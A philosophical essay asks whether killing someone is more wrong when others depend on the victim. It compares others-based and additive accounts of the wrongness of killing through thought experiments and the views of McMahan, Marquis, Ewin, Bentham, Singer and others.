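# Does killing someone become more wrong when others depend on the victim? The "father of five" intuition

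## The question and the distinctions it needs

Most philosophical writing about the wrongness of killing concerns what the killer does to the victim. A killing also changes other people's lives: children lose a parent, a household loses its income, friends grieve. Philosophers disagree about whether these losses affect how wrong the killing was, and many people outside philosophy feel pulled both ways.

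In the *father-of-five case*, two gunmen each shoot and kill a stranger. Both victims are healthy men of forty who have done nothing to deserve it, and both die instantly. One was bringing up five young children on his wages. The other lived alone and had no family or friends, and nobody will miss him. The label covers any comparison of this kind, whether the parent is a father or a mother.

Many people feel that killing the father is worse than killing the man without ties. Many also believe that every innocent person's life has the same protection against murder. In *Not All Killings Are Equally Wrong*, Karhu quotes the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who thought most people regard the murder of a "depressive handicapped octogenarian misanthrope" as just as heinous as the murder of someone "younger or healthier or more valuable to others". A father of five is, in the plainest sense, more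 valuable to others than a man without ties, yet on Dworkin's account most people think this makes no difference. So either one of the two convictions is mistaken, or "worse" and "heinous" refer to different things.

### Three claims about harm to others

The *side-effects* of a killing are its effects on anyone other than the person killed. They can be large, and they can be intended. If a gangster shoots a man in order to orphan his children, the orphaning is still a side-effect. People who say that side-effects matter may mean either of two different things.

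On an *others-based account*, killing is wrong mainly because of what it does to people other than the victim. Shooting the father is wrong mainly because it leaves five children without him. On an *additive account*, killing wrongs the victim whether or not it harms anyone else, and harm to others makes it worse, as the children's loss does here. Both accounts conflict with the view that harm to others makes no difference to how wrong a killing is. Someone who holds that view can still agree that the gunman caused the children a terrible loss.

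These claims are easy to confuse because they share some verdicts. Others-based and additive accounts both imply that the father's killing is worse. They differ on the *hermit case*, the killing of a person whom nobody depends on and nobody will miss. An others-based account gives little reason to think that killing wrong.

In *What Is Wrong with Killing People?*, Ewin (1972) rejected both kinds of account. According to Ewin, ordinary morality treats killing someone without friends, relatives or dependants as "just as wrong" as any other killing, and the reason killing is wrong has to do with the victim, "not with his mother or maiden aunt". A reader can accept one of these claims without the other. The second counts against an others-based account but not against an additive one, since a wrong can have its source in the victim and still be greater when other people suffer from it. Only the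 first claim, that such a killing is "just as wrong", excludes the additive account, and it needs its own argument.

In *Killing and Equality*, McMahan (1995) observed that some factors may make a particular killing worse even though they do not explain what is fundamentally wrong with killing. On a *victim-based account*, killing is wrong mainly because of what it does to the person killed. This is a claim about what is fundamentally wrong with killing, so it leaves open whether the children's loss makes a particular killing worse.

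In a footnote to *Challenges to Human Equality* (2008), McMahan wrote that killing a person in an agonising way may be more seriously wrong than killing the same person painlessly, because the killer then commits two distinct wrongs, causing the agony and causing the death. Causing the death is no more wrong than it would be in a painless killing. On an additive account, orphaning five children can likewise be a separate wrong. Taking the father's life and taking the loner's life could then be equal wrongs, while killing the father would still be worse overall.

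A philosopher may also give different answers for different victims. In *Causing Death and Saving Lives* (1977), Glover held that killing people is wrong partly because it fails to respect their autonomy and partly because being alive has value for them. This is a victim-based view. But according to *The Meaning of Killing*, a review of the book in La Vie des idées, he held that a newborn's death is wrong mainly because of its side-effects, for instance on the parents. The father-of-five case concerns adults, so an others-based view of infants does not settle it.

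### What "more wrong" means

McMahan (2002), in *The Ethics of Killing*, distinguishes two senses of "wrong". In one sense, an act is wrong if, all things considered, nobody ought to do it, and this is a matter of yes or no. In the other, an act's wrongness is the strength of the moral objection to it, which comes in degrees. He thinks this ambiguity explains why it can seem odd to call one murder more wrong than another when both are forbidden. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, compares the two senses to height. A person either is or is not over six feet tall, but someone who is may be barely over or well over. Murder, car theft and breaking a promise to have lunch can all be wrong, but murder is the most serious and breaking the promise the least.

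The *degree of wrongness* of an act is the strength of the objection to it, measured by how much it would take to outweigh that objection. Hurka uses an illustrative threshold: killing an innocent person is permissible only when it saves at least twenty others. The objection to the killing then weighs as much as the reason to save twenty lives. If killing the father of five is more wrong than killing the loner, the threshold should be higher for him, say twenty-two, and if the two killings are equally wrong, the threshold is the same.

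The seriousness of a wrongful killing is harder to measure when the killing also does some good, though too little to justify it. Suppose killing one person would be justified only if it saved at least twenty, and someone kills to save five. If we consider only the strength of the duty he broke, the wrong is as serious as failing to save twenty people. If we subtract the good he did, it is as serious as failing to save fifteen. For acts such as killing, Hurka leans towards a mixture of the two measures, which gives seventeen and a half if they are weighted equally, though he calls it defensible to subtract the good in full. The choice of measure does not affect the father-of-five case as described above, because that killing benefits no one. It would matter if the father had been violent at home and his children were safer without him.

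How wrong a killing is also differs from how much priority it should have in a rescue. Suppose a bystander can stop only one of the two gunmen, and stops the one who is about to shoot the father. This choice does not show that killing the father would be more wrong. McMahan rejects inferences of this kind with an example. A terrorist's bomb is about to kill fifty people, and a gas main is about to explode by accident, killing fifty others and slightly injuring a few more. Someone who can prevent only one of these explosions may reasonably choose the gas main, although no one does wrong when a gas main explodes. The main reason to prevent a killing is to prevent its consequences, and a killing can have worse consequences without being a worse act. Karhu similarly concludes that two killings may be equally hard to justify when each is considered alone, but that it may still matter which victim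 someone chooses when one of the killings is unavoidable.

### Other things being equal

Comparing two killings can show whether dependants make a killing worse only if the killings are alike in every other morally relevant respect. If one gunman tortures the father and another shoots the loner in his sleep, the first killing is worse, but the children may not be the reason. McMahan lists further features that common morality treats as relevant: whether the killer intended the death or merely foresaw it, whether the victim consented, how many people died, and whether the killer had a special tie to the victim, as a parent has to a child. The father-of-five case instead concerns the victim's ties to people who may never meet the killer.

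The victim's own loss is harder to hold equal. A father who dies at forty loses the chance to see his children grow up, which is a loss to him, separate from theirs. A loner who dislikes his life may lose much less. So someone could judge the father's killing worse because of what he himself loses, without giving the children any weight. To isolate the children's loss, the comparison needs a loner who values his future as much as the father values his, perhaps one who is content alone and loves his work.

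The phrase also affects what philosophers mean when they say that all killings of innocent people are equally wrong. The best-known version of this claim is McMahan's *equal wrongness thesis*. Karhu, following McMahan, takes it to cover only killings that do not differ in their effects on third parties. On that reading, the thesis does not cover the father-of-five case, and a person could accept both the thesis and an additive account. The father-of-five intuition conflicts with the broader everyday belief that Dworkin described, which expressly covers victims who are more valuable to others.

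### Harm, wrongs and blame

To harm someone is to make their life go worse. To wrong someone is to treat them in a way that gives them a complaint against the wrongdoer, and usually a claim to an apology or compensation. Either can occur without the other. Healey (2017), in *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, uses the philosopher Arthur Ripstein's example of wronging without harming, in which a stranger lets himself into a house while the owner is out, naps in the bed wearing clean pyjamas and a hairnet, and leaves no trace. Slavny (2025), in *Relational Fault and Unforeseeable Victims*, gives an example of harming without wronging. A man does nothing wrong by setting off an explosion in a quarry where no one ever goes, but the blast injures a paraglider whom a freak storm has blown in from miles away.

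The gunman plainly harms the five children, but it is harder to say whether he also wrongs them, especially if he had no idea that they existed. Slavny changes the quarry example so that hikers often pass through and the man carelessly puts up no fence. The hikers escape, but the paraglider again drops out of the sky and the explosion injures her. Slavny argues that this time the man does wrong her, although nobody could have foreseen her arrival, because he hurt her through an act that was already wrong towards others. If that is right, a killer's ignorance of his victim's children would not by itself prevent him from wronging them. Slavny also considers a narrower principle, which requires the harm to be sufficiently similar to whatever made the act wrong. Losing a parent is a very different harm from being shot, so this principle seems to give less support to the claim that the gunman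 wrongs the children.

An additive account need not depend on whether the killer has wronged each child. The children's suffering might strengthen the objection to the killing simply because it is suffering.

The wrongness of an act also differs from the blameworthiness of the person who did it. Blame depends partly on how serious the act is, but Hurka notes that it can also depend on motive, duress and culpable ignorance. McMahan illustrates the difference with two thieves who each steal an object they believe to be worth $1,000. One object is worth that much, and the other is worth a dollar. The thieves are equally bad characters, but the theft of the one-dollar object is less wrong.

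In the father-of-five case, it is easy to confuse the wrongness of the act with the character of the killer. A gunman who knows about the five children and shoots anyway seems more callous than one who shoots a man without ties, and we can mistake our revulsion at him for a judgment about the act. One check is to reverse the motives, so that a sadist kills the man without ties and a frightened recruit, acting under threats, kills the father. If killing the father still seems worse, the judgment is probably not just about the killers' characters.

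### Dependence and attachment

A father of five typically has children who both rely on him and love him. A *dependant* is a person who relies on the victim for care, income or upbringing. An *attachment* is a bond of love or friendship whose loss causes grief. Someone can be a dependant without having an attachment to the victim, and vice versa.

Dependence and attachment can each exist without the other. Suppose a cold and absent father pays for his children's food, rent and schooling, but none of them can stand him. When he dies, they lose their home but do not grieve. Now suppose a retired uncle neither supports nor looks after anyone, but his family adores him. When he dies, they lose no money or care, but they grieve for years. Someone who thinks dependence makes a killing more wrong should be more troubled by the father's murder, while someone who thinks attachment does should be more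 troubled by the uncle's.

Life insurance or a generous state can replace much of what the cold father contributed, but neither can replace the uncle. Ewin named friends, relatives and dependants separately but dismissed them together. A defender of an additive account might want to keep one group and drop another.

### What the evidence could show

Imagined cases can vary one feature while holding the rest fixed, which no pair of real murders does. How much these cases can show depends on how far moral reactions deserve trust. McMahan presumes that common intuitions are reliable unless they turn out to come from a factual error, collective self-interest or some similarly discrediting source. Moral theories can explain why a reaction might be correct and what else a person who accepts it would have to accept. But Karhu points to a risk of circularity. Philosophers choose among theories of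 killing partly by whether they fit the belief that all killings are equally wrong, and a theory chosen for that reason cannot independently support the belief.

Studies of bereaved children can establish how large the harm is, how long it lasts, and how much of it comes from lost income or care rather than grief. Anyone who holds an additive account needs that information to judge how much worse the father's killing is. But measuring the harm to his children could not show that it affects how wrong it is to kill him.

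Experiments on moral judgment bear on a different part of the dispute, the factual claims about what other people believe. Dworkin made such a claim about what "most people think", as did Ewin in appealing to the "Common Moral Consciousness". Ewin mentions having asked a few acquaintances what is wrong with killing people. Experimenters can ask larger groups, and can ask separately about the act and the killer. Surveys about whom to save measure how much weight people give to dependants when not everyone can be rescued. As the gas main example illustrates, this is weaker evidence about killing. Courts and legislatures make decisions that bind real people, so their practice shows which distinctions a society will act on. But a sentence reflects the offender's blameworthiness as well as the seriousness of the act, so a longer term for killing a parent could come from either.

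## What imagined killings show

Almost every real killing harms someone besides the victim. A philosopher can imagine a killing that harms no one else and see whether it still seems wrong, or add the other people back one at a time and see whether it seems worse.

### The hermit

Marquis (1989), in *Why Abortion is Immoral*, discussed the hermit case while looking for what makes killing wrong. His conclusion concerned abortion, but he started from a killing that everyone in the debate agrees is wrong, that of an adult like himself or his reader. He rejected the idea that killing is wrong because it brutalises the killer. Brutalisation, he argued, means growing used to something hideously immoral, so the act must already be immoral for some other reason. He also rejected the idea that killing is wrong because of the loss to the people left behind, since this cannot explain why it is wrong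 to kill hermits, or people who live fairly independently and "whose friends find it easy to make new friends".

Some people have friends who make new friends easily and may not grieve for long. If killing were wrong only because of the loss to others, killing such a person would be a fairly minor wrong, and it would be more serious if his friends were shyer and found it harder to make new friends. Few people would accept these conclusions.

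The hermit case is used as a counterexample. *Is it Reasonable to "Rely on Intuitions" in Ethics?* (2015) defends this use of judgments about cases, along with two others. A counterexample needs only one secure judgment. If killing the hermit is gravely wrong and nobody else loses anything, then loss to others cannot be what makes every killing gravely wrong. Someone who defends that explanation can deny that nobody else loses anything, perhaps by counting the fear that killings spread through a society, but cannot accept both that claim and the judgment that the killing is gravely wrong.

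Marquis wrote that what "primarily" makes killing wrong is its effect on the victim, who loses everything of value that his future would have held. He added that this need not be the only reason why killing someone with such a future is wrong, so his view allows the effect on the five children to count as well.

Ewin supported his stronger claim, that such a killing is "just as wrong" as any other, with an account of what murder is. He argued that we can tell a killing is murder from the killer's intention, knowledge and state of mind, without waiting to see what happens after the death. He imagined a society with legal euthanasia, in which a man in unbearable pain has made an appointment for his doctor to kill him. A stranger who knows nothing about the appointment breaks in first and shoots him for the joy of killing. The consequences are the same as if the doctor had done it, but the stranger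 has committed murder. Ewin also imagined a child-murderer who says that his victim would very probably have grown up to be another Hitler. Even if he is right, the benefit to everyone else is incidental and does not justify the killing.

On this view, whether the gunman committed murder does not depend on his having orphaned five children. That seems right, but the man who shot the loner committed murder too. The dispute is about whether one murder can be worse than another, and a test for whether a killing is murder cannot settle it. Ewin accepted that a feature can make an act worse without being what makes it wrong. He denied that killing is wrong because it cannot be undone, but he thought its irreversibility could turn "something that was wrong anyway into something worse". Orphaning children might work in the same way.

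### Changing one feature at a time

The hermit case removes every side-effect at once, so it cannot show which of them matter when they are present. To find out, we can change the father-of-five case a little at a time while keeping the other victim the same. He is a man of the father's age who has no ties, enjoys his life and wants it to go on.

Suppose first that the father leaves his children ample savings and that his sister, whom they know well and who has always wanted to raise children, takes them in. They lose him but still have food, schooling and an adult to bring them up. If killing him now seems no worse than killing the loner, the original reaction was about the children's material needs and care. If it still seems worse, their attachment to him must count for something. The example works only if none of the loss shifts to other people, as some would if the sister had to give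 up her career or taxpayers had to pay.

The timing of the help matters too. Suppose nobody has arranged any help for the children, but a week after the murder a wealthy stranger reads about it and adopts all five. It would be odd if the adoption made the killing less wrong. Someone who agrees may prefer to measure the wrong by the harm that was likely when the gunman fired, rather than by what the children went on to suffer.

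Estrangement removes both dependence and attachment. In this case, the father left before his youngest child could walk, pays nothing, and will never come back. His children do not know or care where he lives. The case has to rule out a reconciliation, because losing that chance would harm the children. A newspaper could still truthfully print the headline "Father of five murdered", and some readers would feel that his being a father made the killing worse. But his death takes nothing from the children, so an additive account gives no reason to think his killing worse than the loner's. Anyone who still thinks it worse must either give up that judgment or explain why being a parent matters apart from anything the parent does or means to anyone.

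A father may also be loved without supporting anyone. Suppose an illness keeps him in a care home, while his wife earns the family's income and raises the children, who love him and visit on Sundays. Killing him might even leave the family better off financially, since the home charges fees. If killing him still seems worse than killing the loner, the family's attachment to him must be the reason. With young children, though, attachment is hard to separate completely from dependence, because a father who listens to his daughter for an hour every Sunday is helping to bring her up.

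In the cases so far, the gunman might have known about the family. Now suppose he picks his victim at random on an empty road and doesn't know that the man has children. The children lose as much as before, but the gunman is no more callous than the man who shot the loner. Suppose another gunman wrongly believes that the loner has five young children at home, and shoots him anyway. He is more callous, but he leaves no children without a father. Someone who thinks it is worse to kill the father unknowingly is judging by the harm to the children, while someone who thinks the loner's killing is worse is judging by the killer's state of mind.

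Guilt provides a further test for the case of the gunman who did not know about the five children. In *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, Hurka suggests that a more serious wrong calls for more guilt, whereas a bad motive can call for shame, and the two feelings are easily mixed up. If the gunman reads about the children in the next day's paper, the news changes nothing about why he fired, so it gives him no new reason to be ashamed of his motive. If he should now feel guiltier, that is some evidence that he did something worse than he had realised. The evidence is not conclusive, because a careful driver who hits a child through no fault of his own may also feel terrible, even though he has done nothing wrong.

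Finally, the children may be adults. A man of forty is too young to have five grown children, so both victims must be older, say seventy. The father's children will miss him badly, but they support themselves and don't need him. If killing him seems worse than killing a seventy-year-old loner, grief seems to matter even when the mourners are independent. If it does not, the original reaction probably depended on the children's youth. The comparison has to be between the two seventy-year-olds, since killing the old father may seem less terrible than killing the young one simply because he had fewer years left.

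### Three pairs of villagers

McMahan has argued that two killings may be equally wrong even if one does far more harm, at least when the harm is to the victim. *Killing and Equality* uses the setting of the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers of Charlie Company killed hundreds of Vietnamese villagers. McMahan imagines the company entering a village where two soldiers each wantonly shoot one person, and he varies who the victims are.

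In one pair of imagined victims, Bright is intelligent, imaginative and cheerful, while Dull is slow-witted and gloomy. In another, Rich's money would have given him a much better life than Poor would have had. In the last, Young is twenty, while Old is ninety and may have only weeks to live. One victim in each pair loses far more than the other, but McMahan thinks most people regard the two killings as equally wrong, and he agrees.

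The villagers differ only in what they themselves stand to lose, so this result does not show whether loss to others matters. Someone who doubts the father-of-five intuition may still want to extend it, reasoning that if seventy years of lost life make no difference, the grief of five children cannot make one either. McMahan's other remarks do not settle the question. His 2002 book lists being "well liked or generally despised" among the things that do not affect how wrong it is to kill someone, which sounds close to saying that mourners do not matter. But *Preferences, Death, and the Ethics of Killing*, written in 1992, lists side-effects among the factors that may affect it. The two remarks are consistent if a victim's popularity does not itself make the killing more wrong, but the harm the killing does to other people can.

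Anyone who thinks that killing is more wrong the more it harms the victim has to explain why the soldiers' acts seem equally wrong. McMahan considers three explanations and rejects them all.

Perhaps we are judging the soldiers instead of their acts. Because the soldiers are equally vicious, we may conclude that their acts are equally wrong. McMahan answers that the acts still seem equally wrong to him after he has warned himself against this mistake. He also changes the story so that one soldier kills Young with relish, while the other kills Old with deep reluctance, and only because his comrades would ridicule him if he refused. The killing of Old now involves less harm and a less vicious killer, so someone who was confusing acts with agents should find it less wrong, but McMahan does not. In 1995 he spoke only for himself on this point. In his 2002 book he tells a similar story, in which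 the killer of Young is a student who particularly dislikes him, and says that most people would still find the two killings equally wrong.

Perhaps, instead, both crimes are so terrible that we overlook the difference between them. McMahan recalls a dispute in the 1970s about how many civilians the Khmer Rouge, the communist rulers of Cambodia, had killed. Some commentators thought it made no difference to our judgment of the regime whether the number was 100,000 or 2 million. He replies that people who measure wrongness by harm to the victim cannot use this explanation. If Old had only weeks to live, they must say that killing him was not a great crime, and so not terrible enough to make us overlook the difference. They must also say that killing Young was vastly worse, and a difference that large should be hard to miss.

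This reply does not apply to the father of five. On an additive account, both killings are enormous wrongs even without the children's loss, so if that loss adds little by comparison, people could easily fail to notice the difference. If killing one victim could be justified by saving twenty lives, and killing the father by saving twenty-two, it would not be surprising if the murders seemed equally wrong. So the feeling that they are equally wrong is weak evidence against a small difference, though better evidence against a large one.

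### Which killing to prevent

The last explanation McMahan considers appeals to a competing intuition. Suppose a witness in the village can stop one of the soldiers but not both. It seems that she should save Young. If people ought to prevent the more serious of two wrongs, killing Young must be the more serious wrong.

McMahan answers this partly with his gas main example, which suggests that we should prevent killings mainly because of their consequences. He adds that, as far as wrongdoing matters apart from its consequences, each person should mainly care about not doing wrong himself. So the witness should save Young because Young has far more to lose, even if the two killings are equally wrong.

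The same reasoning applies to the father of five, although McMahan does not apply it there because his cases concern harm to the victim. A witness who stops the father's killer and not the loner's has an excellent reason, since five children get to keep their father. If rockslides instead of gunmen threatened the father and the loner, she would presumably still save the father for the same reason, even though nobody would be doing wrong. Her concern for the children is enough to explain both choices, so we need not suppose that the gunman she stopped was about to commit the greater wrong.

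Her choice would be better evidence if she preferred saving the father more strongly when the men faced gunmen than when they faced a rockslide. Suppose she could save the loner safely in both cases, but would risk a broken arm to save the father from the rockslide instead, and would risk her life to save him from the gunmen. The children would lose as much either way, so something about the killings themselves would have to explain the extra risk.

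Choices about whom to kill can mislead in the same way. McMahan imagines a runaway train that will kill hundreds of people unless a bystander diverts it onto one of two branch lines, with Young trapped on one and Old on the other. He thinks the bystander may divert the train, and he finds it plausible that the bystander should choose to hit Old. In the 2002 book he explains that once killing one or the other is permissible, choosing between them is morally like choosing whom to save. The soldiers have no such justification for shooting either villager. If the father and the loner were trapped on the two lines, many people would probably send the train towards the loner. That would not show that a gunman with no excuse does something worse if he shoots the father than if he shoots the loner.

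This argument shows that a stronger reason to save one victim does not imply that killing that victim is more wrong, but it does not show that the two killings are equally wrong. The witness has reason to save the father because his children would otherwise lose him, and the gunman has that same reason not to shoot. A defender of an additive account can fairly ask why this reason should count for the witness and not for the gunman. McMahan relies on the judgment that the extra harm in the case of Young and Old makes no difference to how wrong the killing is, but many people have the opposite reaction to the case of the father.

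### How much weight the judgments can bear

McMahan describes another pair of soldiers, who kill nobody. One inflicts ten minutes of moderately severe pain on a villager, and the other inflicts an hour of extreme agony on a different villager. Neither victim suffers permanent damage. McMahan accepts the common belief that the greater harm is the greater wrong in this case. He admits he cannot explain why the amount of harm should matter here but not when the victims die, though he suggests that killing may be so complete a failure of respect that nothing else about the victim's loss counts.

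The father's children suffer, perhaps for years, but they do not die, which makes them more like the villagers in pain than like Young or Old. So even if McMahan is right that the wrongness of killing Young does not depend on how many years he loses, the children's suffering may still add to the wrongness of killing their father. The village cases give little reason to think it adds nothing.

The contrast between pain and death also shows that a feature may make a difference in one setting and none in another, so changing one feature at a time can mislead. Kagan (1988), in *The additive fallacy*, criticised the habit of comparing two cases that differ in one feature and then drawing conclusions about how that feature matters everywhere. According to *The Significance of Value Additivity*, this style of argument is pervasive but controversial, and many philosophers think it depends on the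 assumption that the value of a whole equals the sum of the values of its parts. That assumption often fails. For example, tasty ingredients can make a disgusting dish.

Most people would probably agree that stealing a man's savings is worse if the money was feeding five children. Killing him may not be worse for the same reason, because taking a life might make such differences irrelevant, as McMahan thinks it does with differences in the victim's own prospects. Even if killing the father and killing the loner were equally wrong, harm to dependants could still matter in other cases. We also cannot find the children's share of the wrong by subtracting the wrongness of killing the loner from the wrongness of killing the father, unless we already know that the wrong to the victim and the wrong to the children add together.

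Judgments that compare murders are also less secure than the judgment that a single murder is gravely wrong. Hurka points out that people seldom judge how serious a wrong is, and that such judgments are less central to moral thought than judgments about right and wrong, so our intuitions about seriousness may carry less weight. Marquis's argument needs only the judgment that killing a hermit is gravely wrong, which almost everyone accepts. The problem matters much more for Ewin's "just as wrong", McMahan's judgment about Young and Old, and the feeling that killing the father is worse, because each compares one grave wrong with another.

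The father-of-five intuition would be more trustworthy if it changed with the harm to the children. Suppose someone thinks the father's killing is worse than other killings, but less so if his sister takes the children in, and not at all if he was estranged from them. Suppose they also still think it is worse if the gunman didn't know the children existed. We would expect roughly this pattern if the harm to the children were the reason for the judgment. If the intuition stayed just as strong for the estranged father, it would be a reaction to the words "father of five" and would deserve little weight.

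## Theories on which killing is wrong because of the loss to others

An account on which killing is wrong because of the loss to others has trouble explaining why it is wrong to kill a hermit whom nobody would miss. Other commitments can still lead a philosopher to such an account. Utilitarians judge an act by its effects on everyone's happiness, and a death affects many people besides the victim. Epicureans think that death does not harm the person who dies, which seems to leave only the harm to others. One view in medical ethics is that killing is wrong because it destroys relationships.

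### Grief, lost support and fear

According to classical utilitarianism, an act is right only if no alternative would produce a greater balance of pleasure over pain, counting everyone equally. Killing usually fails this test badly. Ebert (2016), in *The Wrongness of Killing*, lists the harms a utilitarian can cite: the victim's terror and pain, the pleasure he would have had later, the killer's remorse and likely punishment, the loss and grief of dependants and loved ones, and the fear among everyone else.

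Jeremy Bentham, who first systematized utilitarianism, classified harms of this kind in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789). He called the bad effects of an act its "mischief". Original mischief falls on the person whom the offender beats, robs or murders. Derivative mischief falls on particular people connected with the victim by interest, because one supports the other, or by sympathy. Secondary mischief falls on the public and consists of alarm, which is the fear of suffering the same fate, and danger, which is the actual chance of it.

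Bentham's example is a highway robbery. The traveller loses his money and is frightened. A creditor who was expecting some of the money and a son who was expecting the rest both go without. The newspapers report the crime, and other travellers grow nervous. They have some reason to, because a robbery can encourage more robberies. It may give someone the idea, and until the authorities punish the robber, it makes punishment look less likely.

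Derivative mischief covers both losses that the father's children suffer, because Bentham's "interest" corresponds roughly to dependence and his "sympathy" to attachment. The total harm of a killing is V + D + A, where V is the harm to the victim, D is the harm to people connected with him, and A is the alarm and danger to everyone else. D is large for the father of five and zero for the hermit.

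Bentham thought that the alarm after a robbery is milder for each frightened person than the victim's own suffering, but much greater in total because so many people feel it. If the same is true of murder, A may be the largest of the three terms for both victims, and the children's loss may make only a modest difference to the sum. But the two killings need not cause equal alarm. News of a murdered hermit might frighten people who live alone more than news of a murdered father would.

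A utilitarian can point to public fear as a reason against killing the hermit. If his neighbours find the body, they will start locking their doors. But the killer may hide the body so well that nobody learns of the crime. Bentham noted that danger can exist without alarm, and a killer who has escaped punishment may well kill again. But if this killer dies of a heart attack on his way home, that danger is gone as well. D and A are then both zero, and only the loss to the hermit himself remains.

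G. E. Moore's case against murder relied heavily on public fear. Ewin reports that Moore argued in *Principia Ethica* that if murder became common, people would feel insecure, and the insecurity would take up time they could put to better use. Ewin replied that tiddlywinks would also take up such time if it became common. Moore accepted that his argument worked only if most of the human race survived. He thought nobody could prove that murdering everyone would be bad without first refuting the pessimists, who think that human life is on the whole an evil. Ewin answered that murdering everyone is a great many murders, each wrong in itself.

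The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale. Suppose the gunman shoots the father and then, just as quickly, all five children, and the family has no other relatives or friends who would grieve or go hungry. If killing the father were wrong mainly because of its later effects on his children, then killing them too would remove most of the objection to killing him. The neighbours' fear would still count against the gunman, but it hardly seems the main thing wrong with killing a family.

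Anyone who counts other people's losses against a killing must also decide whether their gains count in its favour. Ebert imagines a Roman emperor who has lions kill a slave in front of a cheering crowd. The utilitarian R. M. Hare had argued that utilitarians can condemn such shows, because chariot races would have entertained the Romans just as well without the cruelty. Ebert agrees that they can condemn the killing, but objects that they must still treat the crowd's enjoyment as a reason for it that other reasons happen to outweigh. He thinks the enjoyment gives no reason for the killing.

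### The victim's lost happiness

A utilitarian need not hold an others-based account. Peter Singer, in *Practical Ethics* (2011), separates two objections that a hedonistic utilitarian, who counts only pleasure and pain, can make to killing. The direct objection is that the victim would have gone on to be happy. The indirect objection is that people know they have a future and would enjoy life less if they expected to be killed, so a ban on killing makes everyone happier. Singer admits that there is "something odd about objecting to murder" because of its effect on others. He uses the indirect objection only to explain why killing a being who is aware of its own future should be worse than killing one who is not.

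This direct objection applies to killing most hermits. If the hermit enjoys his life and had decades of it left, V is large even when D and A are zero. Suppose, with invented figures, that the father and the hermit are both forty and would each lose forty happy years, and that each of the father's five children would lose as much happiness as two such years contain. Leaving public fear aside, killing the father then destroys fifty years' worth of happiness and killing the hermit destroys forty. Killing the father is worse, but most of the loss in both cases is the victim's. A utilitarian who counts this way holds a view close to an additive account.

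Preference utilitarians, who count the satisfaction of preferences instead of pleasure, also have a direct objection to killing someone who wants to go on living, because it thwarts that preference. Singer explains that on this view it doesn't matter that the victim is no longer alive to mind. Other people's strong preferences could still outweigh the victim's.

Negative utilitarians have a harder time explaining why killing is wrong, because they aim to reduce suffering and do not count lost happiness as a harm. Ewin cites a 1958 paper by R. N. Smart for the objection that negative utilitarianism would require us to kill people whenever we could do it painlessly. Vinding (2015), in *The harm of death*, defends negative utilitarianism partly by pointing out that dying is often extremely painful and that murder seldom makes it less so. An attempt to kill someone can also fail and leave the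 victim permanently disabled. Vinding adds that people depend on one another, so killing someone hurts family and friends and removes a person who helped to reduce suffering in society. These are good reasons not to kill most people, but they give little reason not to painlessly kill a sleeping hermit who helps nobody.

Even for a classical utilitarian, the direct objection depends on the victim's having a good future. Richard Henson argued this in his 1971 article *Utilitarianism and the Wrongness of Killing*, which Ebert discusses at length. Henson compared killing someone instantly and painlessly with leaving him alone. A dead person feels neither pleasure nor pain, which scores zero. If the rest of his life would contain more pain than pleasure, living scores less than zero, so killing him has the better result unless other people lose by it. Henson concluded that utilitarians must want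 to kill someone to spare him even moderate unhappiness, "provided he would not be too much missed". He assumed that only one person in two has more pleasure than pain ahead, and so predicted "a sort of cancerous euthanasia".

Henson's proviso makes the wrongness of the killing depend entirely on the people who would miss the victim. Suppose the father and the loner are both slightly unhappy, and death would benefit each by the equivalent of two happy years. Killing the loner in secret raises total happiness by two. Killing the father benefits him by two but deprives his children of ten, so the total falls by eight. For unhappy victims, then, classical utilitarianism does work like an others-based account, since killing the father is wrong only because of the loss to his children.

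L. W. Sumner replied that killing someone and leaving him alone are not the only options. If a man is unhappy, "why not make him happy instead?" A utilitarian has to choose the best available act, and befriending the unhappy loner would usually do far more good than shooting him.

Ebert thinks this reply fails for some people, and gives the example of a woman called Susan. She has a painful disease, a few months to live, and no prospect of effective relief, but she wants to live and would fight anyone who tried to kill her. A classical utilitarian can still condemn killing her, because her family would grieve and nobody could feel safe in a society where a stranger might kill them after deciding that their prospects were hopeless. Ebert accepts that such reasons nearly always lead utilitarians to the right verdict about killing people against their will. He objects to the reasons themselves,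 because he thinks the wrongness of killing Susan should have something to do with Susan. If she had no family and nobody discovered the crime, a classical utilitarian who looked only at consequences would have no objection to killing her.

Hare gives the best utilitarian reply on behalf of such victims by distinguishing two levels of moral thinking. As Singer explains it, at the critical level we may work out what would have the best results in strange cases, including secret killings. But in everyday life we think at the intuitive level, and because we are hurried, angry, self-interested and poor at prediction, we do better to keep to a few firm principles. Singer compares these principles to a tennis coach's instructions, which win a player more points over a season than improvising does. Respect for the lives of people who want to go on living is presumably one of these principles.

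This helps with the cases of the hermit and Susan. If people were taught to check whether anyone would miss the victim, they would be prone to the mistakes Hare worried about, since a would-be killer can easily persuade himself that nobody will. So a utilitarian has reason to teach people to protect everyone's life equally, whether or not a killing does more harm when the victim has dependants. But Singer acknowledges that, at the critical level, a utilitarian must accept that a secret killing could sometimes have the better result. Hare's reply shows why nobody should be willing to kill Susan, but it is less successful at explaining what would be wrong with killing her on the rare occasion when breaking the principle did more good than harm.

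### If death does not harm the victim

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is not bad for the person who dies. His argument assumes that whatever is bad for someone must be bad for him at some time. Death cannot be bad for him while he is alive, because it has not happened yet, or afterward, because he no longer exists. The pain of dying may be very bad, but it comes before death, and a killer can avoid causing any.

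If we also assume that killing is wrong only because of the harm it does, then a painless killing can be wrong only because it harms someone other than the victim. Few people want to accept this, but the argument about death still has supporters. Sprigge (1989), in *Utilitarianism and Respect for Human Life*, wrote that the old arguments, as the Roman poet Lucretius gave them, seemed to him "unassailable".

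An Epicurean can easily explain the father-of-five intuition. The children outlive their father and suffer, while the death of a man whom nobody misses harms no one. But this makes it hard to explain why killing such a man is wrong. An Epicurean can say that killings frighten the public or make killers more callous, but some killings do neither. Even when these explanations give the right verdict, they leave out what seems to be the main reason, which is the victim's own objection to being killed. The father has this objection too, and it has nothing to do with his children.

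The most direct response is to reject the argument about death. Susanne Burri defends the view that death is bad for someone because of the good life he misses by dying. On this view, we compare the life he had with the longer life he would otherwise have had, so we don't need to find a moment after death at which he suffers. Marquis thought this kind of loss explained why killing is wrong, and the hermit can suffer it too.

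A utilitarian could also accept the Epicurean argument and still count the lost happiness. If the hermit lives for another forty happy years, the world contains more happiness than if he dies today, whether or not his death is bad for him. This is a reason not to kill him, but a peculiar one, because the lost happiness makes neither the hermit nor anyone else worse off.

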